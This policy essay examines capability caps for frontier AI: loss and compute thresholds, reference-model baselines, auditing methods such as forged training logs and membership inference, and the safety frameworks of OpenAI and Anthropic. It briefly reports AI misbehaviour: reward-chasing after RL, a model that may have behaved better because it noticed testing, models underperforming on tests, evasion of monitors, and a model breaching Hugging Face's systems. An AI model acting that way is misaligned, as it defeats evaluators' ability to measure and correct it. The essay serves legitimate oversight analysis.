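A developer under a cap on loss has a reason to make its loss look worse. Kaplan points out that doing so would do the developer almost no harm, because customers aren't paying for a low loss. According to 机器之心, a developer could change how it shrinks the training steps toward the end of pretraining, or train the model partly toward some goal other than predicting the next token. Either can raise the measured loss without making the finished product worse. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that assigns zero probability to the letter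 Z has an infinite loss on any text containing that letter, because the logarithm of zero is infinite, yet the model could be extremely capable. To score worse on a capability index, by contrast, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

An honest developer would also respond to the cap. If it can't lower the loss any further, it can apply more reinforcement learning to a smaller pretrained model. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous than what the cap prevents. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and heavy training on one that accidentally rewards the wrong behavior can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests for bad behavior, where lower is better, four models with the same later training scored from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

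Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model that most often seemed aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it noticed the test. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less evidence for monitors that read it. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects monitors to improve along with the models they watch. Settling the question would take an experiment that compares the two routes at equal capability, and neither company has published one.

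Laws based on computing power have a similar gap. California and New York both use a threshold of $10^{26}$ training operations to define frontier models. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below that threshold because better algorithms reduced the computation they needed. Limits on computation and on loss each restrict one way of making a model more capable, and developers can still use the others.

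Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures of the finished model: a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade the programs that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit on the index would be an absolute threshold on a shared scale, since models from different companies can take the same tests. The test conditions must also match for the scores to be comparable. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so the three-point lead of Fable 5.2 over GPT-6.2 Astra may partly reflect the setup. The measure of research speed is relative, because it compares how fast researchers work with AI to how fast they would work without it. Earlier trials measured the same kind of uplift, but for biology novices instead of AI developers.

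Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day delay before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The delay doesn't depend on any of the measures above. It gives Anthropic's staff time to test the model but doesn't limit how capable the model can be.

### Human ability as the baseline

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

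In a statement quoted by Landymore, Altman wrote that the limits can rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow. Better safety would justify a larger tolerance, but someone would have to make and defend that decision. Growing human abilities would raise the baseline without any such decision. Suppose people score 100 on some scale and the tolerance is 20, so an AI system may score up to 120. If people with AI tools then reach 115, and the rule counts this as human ability, the limit rises to 135. Developers could therefore loosen their own cap by selling better AI tools. A baseline of people working without AI would avoid this, but it would become harder to measure as fewer people worked that way.

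The rule also has to specify which people the system is compared with. The limit would be very different for an average adult, the best expert in a field, and a company with thousands of employees. A system can be far ahead of people at one task and behind them at another, so a single limit on the difference requires combining performance across tasks into one number.

For that number, Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. But predicting text is a poor way to compare models with people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that people were worse at guessing the next token in ordinary text than even a small version of GPT-3, which could hardly do any useful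 work alone. If human perplexity were the baseline, AI systems would have passed it years before they could match people at most jobs.

Tests of practical skill have a more meaningful human score, but they stop being informative once models get every question right, which is where a limit on superintelligence would have to apply. Loss keeps falling past that point, but using it to set the limit would require working out which loss corresponds to human ability on practical tasks. The GPT-4o and o3 figures show that this depends on the training done after the loss is measured.

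Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They leave society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair to the text as it stands, but having to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold would constrain companies if they agreed on a threshold. In practice, the threshold would be a loss value. A company could then comply without comparing its model with a person, which would turn the relative cap into an absolute one.

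## Whether an outsider can check the comparison

A cap is of little use if only the developer can tell whether the developer has complied. To verify a relative cap, an auditor has to check that the reference model is what the developer says it is, that the developer tested both models equally hard, and that the difference between them is within the tolerance.

A developer can easily cheat by tampering with the reference model. Suppose a reference model trained without virology data would score 35% on a virology test, and a new model may score up to five points higher, or 40%. If the developer secretly adds virology papers to the reference model's training data and its score rises to 45%, the limit rises to 50%. A new model that scores 48% then passes, and nothing about that model looks suspicious.

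### Why a model's parameters don't reveal its training data

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that inspecting the reference model can't prove what data the developer left out, because training on different datasets can produce the same parameters.

Their argument starts with a single training step. The program takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the parameters, and applies the average change. Different batches can have the same average. If two examples would change a parameter by 4 and 0, and two others by 1 and 3, both pairs give an average change of 2. A developer who has to delete the first example can therefore leave the model unchanged and claim that the second pair produced that step.

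A training log doesn't prove that a developer deleted data. It lists the batch used at each step and includes saved copies of the parameters, so an auditor can repeat a step and check whether it produces the next copy. Researchers designed these logs to catch people who steal a finished model and claim to have trained it. A thief would have to invent a whole log, but a developer who only pretends to delete data already has a genuine one and can replace just the batches that contain the supposedly deleted examples. The auditor has to allow for small errors because different computers round numbers differently, so a forged batch only has to reproduce the next copy within that margin.

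Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. To forge a step, they drew many random batches without the unwanted image and kept the one whose update came closest to the original update. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged parameters were about $10^{-6}$ away from the real ones. Larger batches made forging easier, because the average over many examples is close to the average over the whole dataset. The error stayed below $10^{-4}$ even when they drew every batch from the same 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data. A developer could use such a log to claim that it had deleted nearly all of its data.

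They conclude that the only claim about unlearning that anyone can audit is that the developer ran a particular procedure. They also say it is incorrect to define unlearning as closeness to a retrained model, but their result doesn't require that conclusion. Closeness can be the right goal even if nobody can confirm from one set of parameters that a developer reached it. A certificate of $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning has the same limitation, because it describes a procedure and the auditor still has to check that the developer followed it.

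Forging also works best for small deletions. Removing one digit from 60,000 barely affects the average update, but removing all of virology changes the data systematically, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone could forge a log to hide that. With a reference model, the auditor worries that the developer trained on virology papers but handed over a log that lists harmless documents instead. A few papers would probably be easier to hide this way than a large collection.

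Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, argue that auditors could catch forgeries. They calculated how many of all possible data points would produce nearly the same update as the deleted one. Their general upper limit on the size of this set shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error, $d$ is the number of values in a data point and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. When $d-r$ is 20, cutting the allowed error to a tenth shrinks the limit by a factor of ten billion. Forgers would therefore need very unusual data, which statistical tests could flag. Dixit and colleagues also cite experiments by Suliman and colleagues in which forged batches usually caused larger errors than the ordinary randomness of training. If that holds in general, an auditor can choose an allowed error that accepts honest logs and rejects forged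 ones.

Data points that are rare among all possible ones may be common in a real dataset, because datasets contain near-copies. For example, virology papers that report the same finding could substitute for one another. Statistical tests on the training data also require the auditor to have access to it, and companies usually keep it secret.

### Auditing the training run

*Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a 2025 survey of ways to verify unlearning, describes stronger kinds of evidence. Trusted hardware runs training in a protected part of the processor that isolates the code and data, which makes it harder for the operator to tamper with the records. A cryptographic proof lets an auditor confirm that a computer did a calculation correctly without repeating it. A hash chain protects the log by giving each entry a short fingerprint that depends on the entry before it, so changing an old entry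 changes all the later fingerprints.

These tools don't prevent forging on their own, because a computer can correctly carry out training steps on batches that the developer chose in bad faith. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, designed a system that also restricts the choice of batches. It works in four steps:

1. The developer publishes commitments to the dataset and the model. These work like sealed envelopes: they hide the contents, but the developer can't change the contents later.
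2. After a deletion request, the developer retrains the model from scratch without the deleted records. A verifiable random function picks the batches, so the developer can't select convenient ones.
3. The developer produces a zero-knowledge proof that the new model came from the committed dataset minus those records. The proof reveals neither the data nor the model.
4. The developer also proves how closely each example's update resembles that of the deleted record, which exposes near-copies that would have the same effect.

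The same approach could show that a reference model was trained on a particular filtered dataset. It would be expensive, since the developer has to train the model in full and produce the proof. It also wouldn't show that the filter worked, because the proof would still be valid if the committed dataset contained a virology paper under a harmless label. To check the filter, someone would have to search the dataset itself, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement. Thudi and colleagues likewise expect that verified computation will need accompanying controls on where the data came from.

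### Guessing what was in the training data

Auditors who can't see a model's training data can try membership inference, which means guessing whether an item was in that data. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so the simplest method treats an unusually high probability as a sign that the text was in the training data. An auditor could use it to look for signs of virology papers in a model that should have been trained on none, or of deleted records in a model that was meant to unlearn them.

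It is hard to decide what counts as unusually high. A model may predict a paper well because the paper is plainly written or other documents quote it. The right comparison is with the same model trained without that paper. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that anyone who accuses a developer has to show that their method rarely produces false accusations. Measuring the rate of false accusations would require training new models without the paper, and outsiders have neither the full training data nor the money to do it.

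The usual substitutes are misleading. Some researchers measure false accusations on articles published after the model's training ended, but those articles mention newer events, so the method may only be detecting their dates. Others use unpublished drafts of the same article, but once an article is published, other people quote and discuss it, and the model may learn about it from them.

A publisher can avoid the problem by adding a random nine-digit number to each article before publication. An auditor later ranks all billion possible numbers by the probability the model assigns them. If neither the article nor a copy of its number influenced the training, the real number is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, so it has a one-in-a-million chance of landing in the top 1,000. This test could expose a developer who had secretly trained the reference model on virology papers, but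 it couldn't prove that a developer hadn't done so, because a model can learn an article's findings without memorizing its number.

Membership inference is also weak against large language models. Researchers often report the probability that a method ranks a random training item above a random unused one, which is 50% for guessing. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, a 2025 study, this figure stayed below 70% for models of every size under typical training conditions, even though the attackers had many reference models. Fine-tuned models are easier targets. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 82.6% for a new method that uses a reference model and about 60% for methods without one. The new method still found only 19.8% of the training items in one dataset when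 the researchers limited false alarms to 1%.

### New ways to audit unlearning

Researchers often judge an unlearning method by how badly membership inference attacks perform against it, but this can rank methods wrongly. In the experiments in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024), some unlearning methods scored better than retraining on this measure, even though a retrained model has never seen the deleted data. The attacks have biases, such as misclassifying easy pictures as training pictures.

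Tu and colleagues borrowed a solution from cryptography, where researchers model a security test as a game between a defender and an attacker. Their game uses two equal sets of pictures, A and B. In the first round, the developer trains a model on A and then makes it unlearn A, while B stays unused. In the second round, the sets swap roles. In each round, the attacker tries to tell the unlearned set from the unused one.

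Suppose the attacker's bias leads it to label 60% of A and 50% of B as training data when the model has seen neither. With retraining, the difference between the unlearned and unused sets is +10 points in the first round and −10 in the second, so the average is zero. Now suppose a poor unlearning method leaves traces that add 10 points to whichever set the model unlearned. The differences become +20 and 0, and their average of 10 is the effect of the traces alone.

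This test removes the bias, but the attacker is still weak. On a scale where 1 is perfect unlearning, retraining scored 0.993 and the best of the faster methods scored 0.888, but a model that had unlearned nothing still scored 0.587. The test also requires the developer to train the original model twice.

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) separates two questions that earlier tests often mixed up: whether an attacker can tell that a record was once in the training data, and whether the unlearned model treats the record as a retrained model would. Its tests also target the records that models memorize most strongly instead of random ones. With false alarms limited to 1%, they detected up to 54% of the targeted seven-word sequences that a language model was supposed to have forgotten through one common unlearning method.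 Tests that average over random records had missed much of this. An auditor who relies only on an average could therefore approve a method that fails for the most exposed records.

An audit can also estimate the tolerance $\varepsilon$. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) repeatedly train a model with a random half of some candidate batches, unlearn those batches, and guess from the final model which half they used. If unlearning were perfect, they would guess correctly half the time. The more often they guess correctly, the larger $\varepsilon$ must be.

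The audit found no evidence against the guarantees of two certified methods. Most of the uncertified methods did badly. Continuing to train on the retain set gave a lower bound of about 16 on Shakespeare's plays, so some outcome was at least nine million times as likely as under perfect unlearning. The worst result for image classifiers, 142.5, came from a method that users might have trusted because it has a certificate, but the certificate assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks don't have.

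A low result is harder to interpret. For one simple method with a certified $\varepsilon$ of 800, the audit could only show that $\varepsilon$ was at least about 9. The true value might be much lower than 800, or the auditor might have missed something. Each result for the uncertified methods took 60 rounds of training and unlearning, which is manageable for small models but not for a leading language model.

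Two other approaches do not use the comparison with a retrained model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on that comparison "generally not auditable". It proposes testing whether a model's outputs are statistically independent of the removed information, and proves that a model that passes this test and stays useful is also close to the retrained one.

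Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use independence differently in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*. The pictures used to train a model all shape the same parameters, so the model's responses to them should be slightly related. The researchers split the pictures the model is supposed to have forgotten into two halves and measure how strongly its responses to one half depend on its responses to the other. They then check whether the result is closer to the result for pictures known to have been used in training or for pictures known not to have been. On image classifiers, the test's accuracy ranged from poor to perfect, and it generally worked better with larger sets of pictures.

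This requires no retraining, but the developer has to say truthfully which pictures it trained on. The method also assumes that the forgotten data are a random sample. Virology papers resemble one another whether or not a model was trained on them, so similarities that come from their shared subject could be misread as evidence of training.

All these audits test whether particular data influenced a model. They can help verify a reference model, but measuring how much virology the new model knows still requires a test of knowledge. Relearning tests and comparisons of activations can add evidence about hidden knowledge, provided the reference model is genuine.

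### Showing that the difference is small enough

Once the auditor trusts the reference model, the scores have to support the claim that the new model is no more than a certain amount better. As in the trials with people, failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a small test can miss a large difference.

A non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one, puts the burden of proof on the developer. The developer has to produce enough evidence to reject the assumption that the new model exceeds the reference by at least the tolerance. At a one-sided 5% level, the model passes if the measured difference plus 1.645 standard errors is below the tolerance, so a model exactly at the tolerance has a 5% chance of passing.

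If both models truly score $p$ and answer separate sets of questions, the number of questions per model that gives an 80% chance of passing is

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 2p(1-p)}{\tau^2}.$$

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. With both models scoring near 50% and a tolerance of five points, $n$ is about 1,235. If the tested model is really two points better than the reference, only three points of the tolerance remain, and $n$ rises to about 3,435.

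The developer can reduce these numbers by giving both models the same questions. Questions that are hard or easy for every model then no longer add noise to the comparison. Only the questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly matter, and their share, $s$, replaces $2p(1-p)$ in the formula.

| Share of questions that only one model gets right | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 50% (the models' mistakes are unrelated) | 1,235 |
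| 30% | 740 |
| 20% | 495 |
| 10% | 250 |

The biology test that O'Brien and colleagues cleaned up has 868 questions. If two equally good models score near 50% and their mistakes are unrelated, the new model has about a 67% chance of passing with a five-point tolerance. If exactly one of the models is right on 20% of the questions, the chance rises to 95%. These figures assume the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same paper provide less information than ten about different papers.

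The formula also doesn't account for the randomness of training. A developer could train ten reference models honestly and present only the one with the highest score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten will be about three points above the average, which raises the limit by the same amount. The auditor should therefore require the developer to declare in advance how many reference models it will train, and base the limit on their average score.

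### Testing both models equally hard

A developer can also pass by testing the new model too weakly or the reference too thoroughly. Suppose the reference model has a 10% chance of solving each test problem per attempt and the new model has a 20% chance. If the tester gives the new model one attempt per problem but gives the reference ten and counts any success, the new model scores 20% and the reference 65%. The stronger model then appears to be far below the cap.

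Even when both models get the same number of attempts, the result depends on what that number is. With one attempt each, the scores differ by 10 points. With ten each, the scores are 89% and 65%, a difference of 24 points. If the tolerance is 15 points, the same model passes the first test and fails the second, so the cap has to specify the number of attempts along with the tools and time allowed.

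Under MARIA, Chen and colleagues' method for comparing a new system with an existing one, evaluators use identical inputs and fixed budgets and record every assumption. They can compare the systems' consistency, capability, and performance against each other in games such as persuasion contests. One system counts as better only if it does at least as well on every chosen dimension and better on at least one. If the results conflict, the evaluators call the systems incomparable and say which further tests might settle the matter. This prevents a developer from using a good average score to hide a dangerous skill.

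Chen and colleagues applied part of the method to the office that wanted a language model to replace one of its two reviewers. The model's scores were stable across ten repeats of the same evaluation, but they differed systematically from people's and changed slightly more when the wording changed. There were also signs that the model might favor large vendors. These comparisons don't show which reviewer was right. Chen and colleagues warn that tests based on agreement may be invalid if one system has trained on the other's data. This could easily happen when a company trains a new model on an older one's outputs.

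Identical settings can still be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another. When the tester can't make the comparison perfectly equal, they should put more effort into the new model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because this makes the new model look more dangerous rather than less. Models may also underperform in tests, so a low score can be misleading even if the tester made a fair effort.

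### Who keeps the reference model

As tests improve, auditors will want to rerun the comparison, which means running the reference model on new questions. Someone therefore has to keep the model's parameters, and the software and tools it needs to run, after the developer retires it. If the developer publishes a fingerprint of the parameter file when the regulator approves the model, later auditors can confirm that nobody has swapped the model, though the fingerprint doesn't show how the developer trained it.

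Who should keep the reference model depends on what kind of model it is. O'Brien and colleagues could publish their filtered models because these lack the dangerous knowledge, so anyone can keep a copy. Publishing a company's previous frontier model would give everyone its abilities, so a regulator or an independent archive would have to store it securely. If the developer keeps the only copy, it can end the comparison by deleting the file. A competitor's model is the least dependable reference, because its owner can change or withdraw it.

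In late 2026, even a leading company may have only customer access to a rival's models. Anthropic's December comparison, for example, used OpenAI's models in their public setup. Customer access is enough to compare test scores while both models are still available, but it doesn't include the training data, the logs or the ability to repeat the training, which most of the audits above require. Naderloui and colleagues, for example, assume that an honest developer checks the unlearned model against a retrained one.

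A regulator could make deeper access a condition of using a reference model. Like the French rail inspectors, it could refuse any reference whose record it can't check and set an absolute threshold instead.

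## The baselines that companies and the EU use

AI companies mostly choose their own baselines, in safety frameworks that they write, apply and revise themselves. Each framework lists the abilities the company considers dangerous and the protections it promises once a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund, two AI policy researchers at GovAI.

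A company needs a baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need special protection, and it may use a different one to decide how much protection is enough. For example, it can measure a model's danger against the tools available in a fixed year but adjust its safeguards as its rivals change theirs.

### OpenAI's baselines of 2021 and 2024

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three fields. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

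| Field | Comparison for "High" | Comparison for "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Tools available in 2021 | None |
| Cybersecurity | Today's obstacles to large attacks, with no date | None |
| AI self-improvement | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | The pace of progress in 2024 |

In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so neither it nor any later chatbot can raise this baseline. The "Critical" threshold doesn't depend on what other tools can do. A model reaches it if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

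To belong in OpenAI's framework, a danger must be "net new", meaning that people couldn't already cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with existing tools but without frontier AI. OpenAI also uses 2021 here, as an example date for existing tools.

OpenAI rates a model "High" for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. "Critical" means full automation of AI research. One sign of it would be a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace the company could sustain for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Researchers already had AI coding tools in 2024, so the 2024 baseline includes some help from AI.

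### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Section 4.3 of the framework deals with a different comparison. Another developer might release a system with High or Critical capability and protect it less well than OpenAI has promised to protect its own. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that field, on three conditions:

1. It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
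2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that the other developer's release raises the risk in the world and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 20%. Attackers turned away by OpenAI can now use the rival's model. The third condition would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards until they stop only 21% of attempts, so the real limit is the first condition. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

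Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Section 4.3 could allow this, but only if the rival lacks comparable safeguards and OpenAI still meets the three conditions.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, recommends whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. One factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", which includes models from other companies that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework doesn't require a separate public notice when this factor affects the recommendation, so a competitor's model could influence a decision without OpenAI invoking section 4.3.

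### OpenAI's legal framework and the unfinished rewrite

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new laws in California and the EU, and said that its older *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. The new framework covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The new framework also adds two kinds of risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

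The new framework sorts models into tiers, and the tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons use two different baselines. Tier 2 repeats the comparison with the tools of 2021. Tier 1 is for models that offer minimal advantage over publicly available information or search engines, with no date specified for either. Search engines now give AI-written answers, so a model could offer little more than today's search engines and still give novices far more help than the tools of 2021 did. Such a model would fit both tiers, and the fixed baseline would have an effect only if OpenAI put the model in tier 2.

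For loss of control, OpenAI's baseline is human experts. A tier 2 model has about the same impact as an expert carrying out long and complex tasks, and a tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. Under the chapter on assessing and reducing risk, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless further measures reduce it. The chapter has no clause like section 4.3.

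In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached the "Critical" level. On 18 August 2026 it announced a rewrite. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives two reasons: an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

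On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, but still linked to the framework of April 2025. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described early guidelines for the evidence needed before a training run, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI appears not to have published a new *Preparedness Framework* by early December 2026, so the baselines of 2021 and 2024 and the clause about rivals are still its latest published rules.

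### Anthropic's first policy left out its rivals

Anthropic (2023) took the opposite position on competitors in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after laboratory biosafety levels, and placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with using tools such as search engines and textbooks.

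According to a footnote, this baseline could change, and Anthropic might lower a model from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defenses against biological attacks improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But it would not count the effects of other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which one company's dangerous model makes it acceptable for another to release its own.

This baseline is hard to apply because nobody could reliably identify which web pages owe something to a language model. Suppose someone uses a rival's chatbot to write a guide to a dangerous technique and posts it online, where search engines find it. The information is now more widely available, which could loosen the rule, but the rule must not loosen because of another company's model. Fixing the baseline at a particular date avoids this problem.

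The first policy had one exception for the conduct of others. Williams and Freund quote a clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2, from October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would also press the US government to act.

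So by 2024 Anthropic's safeguards already depended partly on its rivals, although few readers noticed. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Most people took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

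### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended the promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will keep at least its existing ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons. It now recommends the stronger standard, that developers should make a strong argument that their models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" that standard alone.

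The company describes the reason as a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer pauses to build better protections while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The world could then be less safe than if no developer had paused.

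This argument works only if competitors wouldn't slow down too, and if the cautious company does more good by staying at the frontier than harm by adding another dangerous model. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The change was therefore a precaution against future competition, and it did not lower any of Anthropic's existing protections.

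Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about the new version but became more positive as they studied it. They mainly worry that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but defends the release won't attract the attention that a pause would. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

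However, they think the old promise was weaker than it appeared, and that an honest account of what a company will do is better than a commitment it won't keep. The exception for rivals also created a bad incentive, because a company that wants to use it has to argue that its model adds little risk, even when that isn't true. The old thresholds gave companies a similar incentive to understate risk, because declaring that a model had crossed one would trigger expensive protections or a pause.

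Anthropic's policy change has been described as a new starting point for safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could relax them if rivals did less. Under the new one, it begins with looser requirements and tightens them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. If every company met the strict standard, the two policies would lead to much the same protections. They differ most when information about rivals is poor, because Anthropic then keeps the requirements it started with.

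### The baselines in version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, uses several baselines.

Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons uses a baseline from 2023. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold had no such date in version 3.0, before Anthropic rewrote it in May. The baseline excludes today's rival models, as in the first policy, but includes the early chatbots that the first policy left out. Help that GPT-4 could give in 2023 wouldn't count toward the threshold, although it would count under OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

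The threshold for simpler weapons has no stated baseline. A model meets it if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, and that judgment depends on whether the evaluator assumes those people have a textbook, a search engine or another chatbot.

For AI research, Anthropic compares progress with its own history. In version 3.0, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. In version 3.4, the test is met if AI systems could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if overall progress has doubled, or is likely to, for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automated research. The new rate must be double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. For example, if models normally improve by a factor of nine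 in a year, doubling the rate means two years' worth of improvement in one year, or a factor of $9^2=81$.

Anthropic clarified in July that a constant pace doesn't cross this threshold, even if progress would be much slower without AI. Suppose a shortage of chips halves the pace of research and AI tools double it. The pace is back where it started, so the threshold isn't met, although a trial comparing researchers with and without the tools would show that AI had doubled their progress. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, and a steady pace may simply continue. But a company could become heavily dependent on AI researchers without crossing it.

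### Reporting absolute risk and approving comparisons

Anthropic no longer promises to keep absolute risk acceptable, but it promises to report that risk. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which has to analyze the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' systems.

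The policy has special rules for what it calls marginal risk analysis, which here means arguing that Anthropic's own systems look less risky given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of competitors. It must also explain how much the comparison affected the decision, what benefits the company expects from continuing, and what the company has done to warn the public and seek regulation.

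Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, must also approve it. This requirement makes the comparison harder to use quietly than the review of rivals' models in OpenAI's framework. However, someone at Anthropic still decides when a role is major, and outsiders see only the published version of the report.

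External review is required only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has removed information readers would need to judge the risk. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review. Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic largely grades "its own homework" under version 3.0 therefore also applies to most reports under version 3.4.

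Competitors also appear in an appendix, where they can make the rules stricter:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and a clear lead | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
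| One competitor has a much better safeguard at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table doesn't cover the case that the collective-action argument describes, in which rivals are close behind and poorly protected. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in situations the appendix doesn't cover, but it doesn't commit to doing so. In 2023, however, it specifically said that a rival's model should make no difference in this case.

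### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Other companies' frameworks mostly compare a model with what is available at the time. Under version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, Google DeepMind assesses whether a model gives attackers enough uplift to cause additional harm on a severe scale, and whether it speeds up AI development substantially beyond historical rates. In the February 2025 version, the company gave a reason similar to Anthropic's for looking at competitors. It argued that the recommended protections would work for society only if all relevant developers adopted them, so its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

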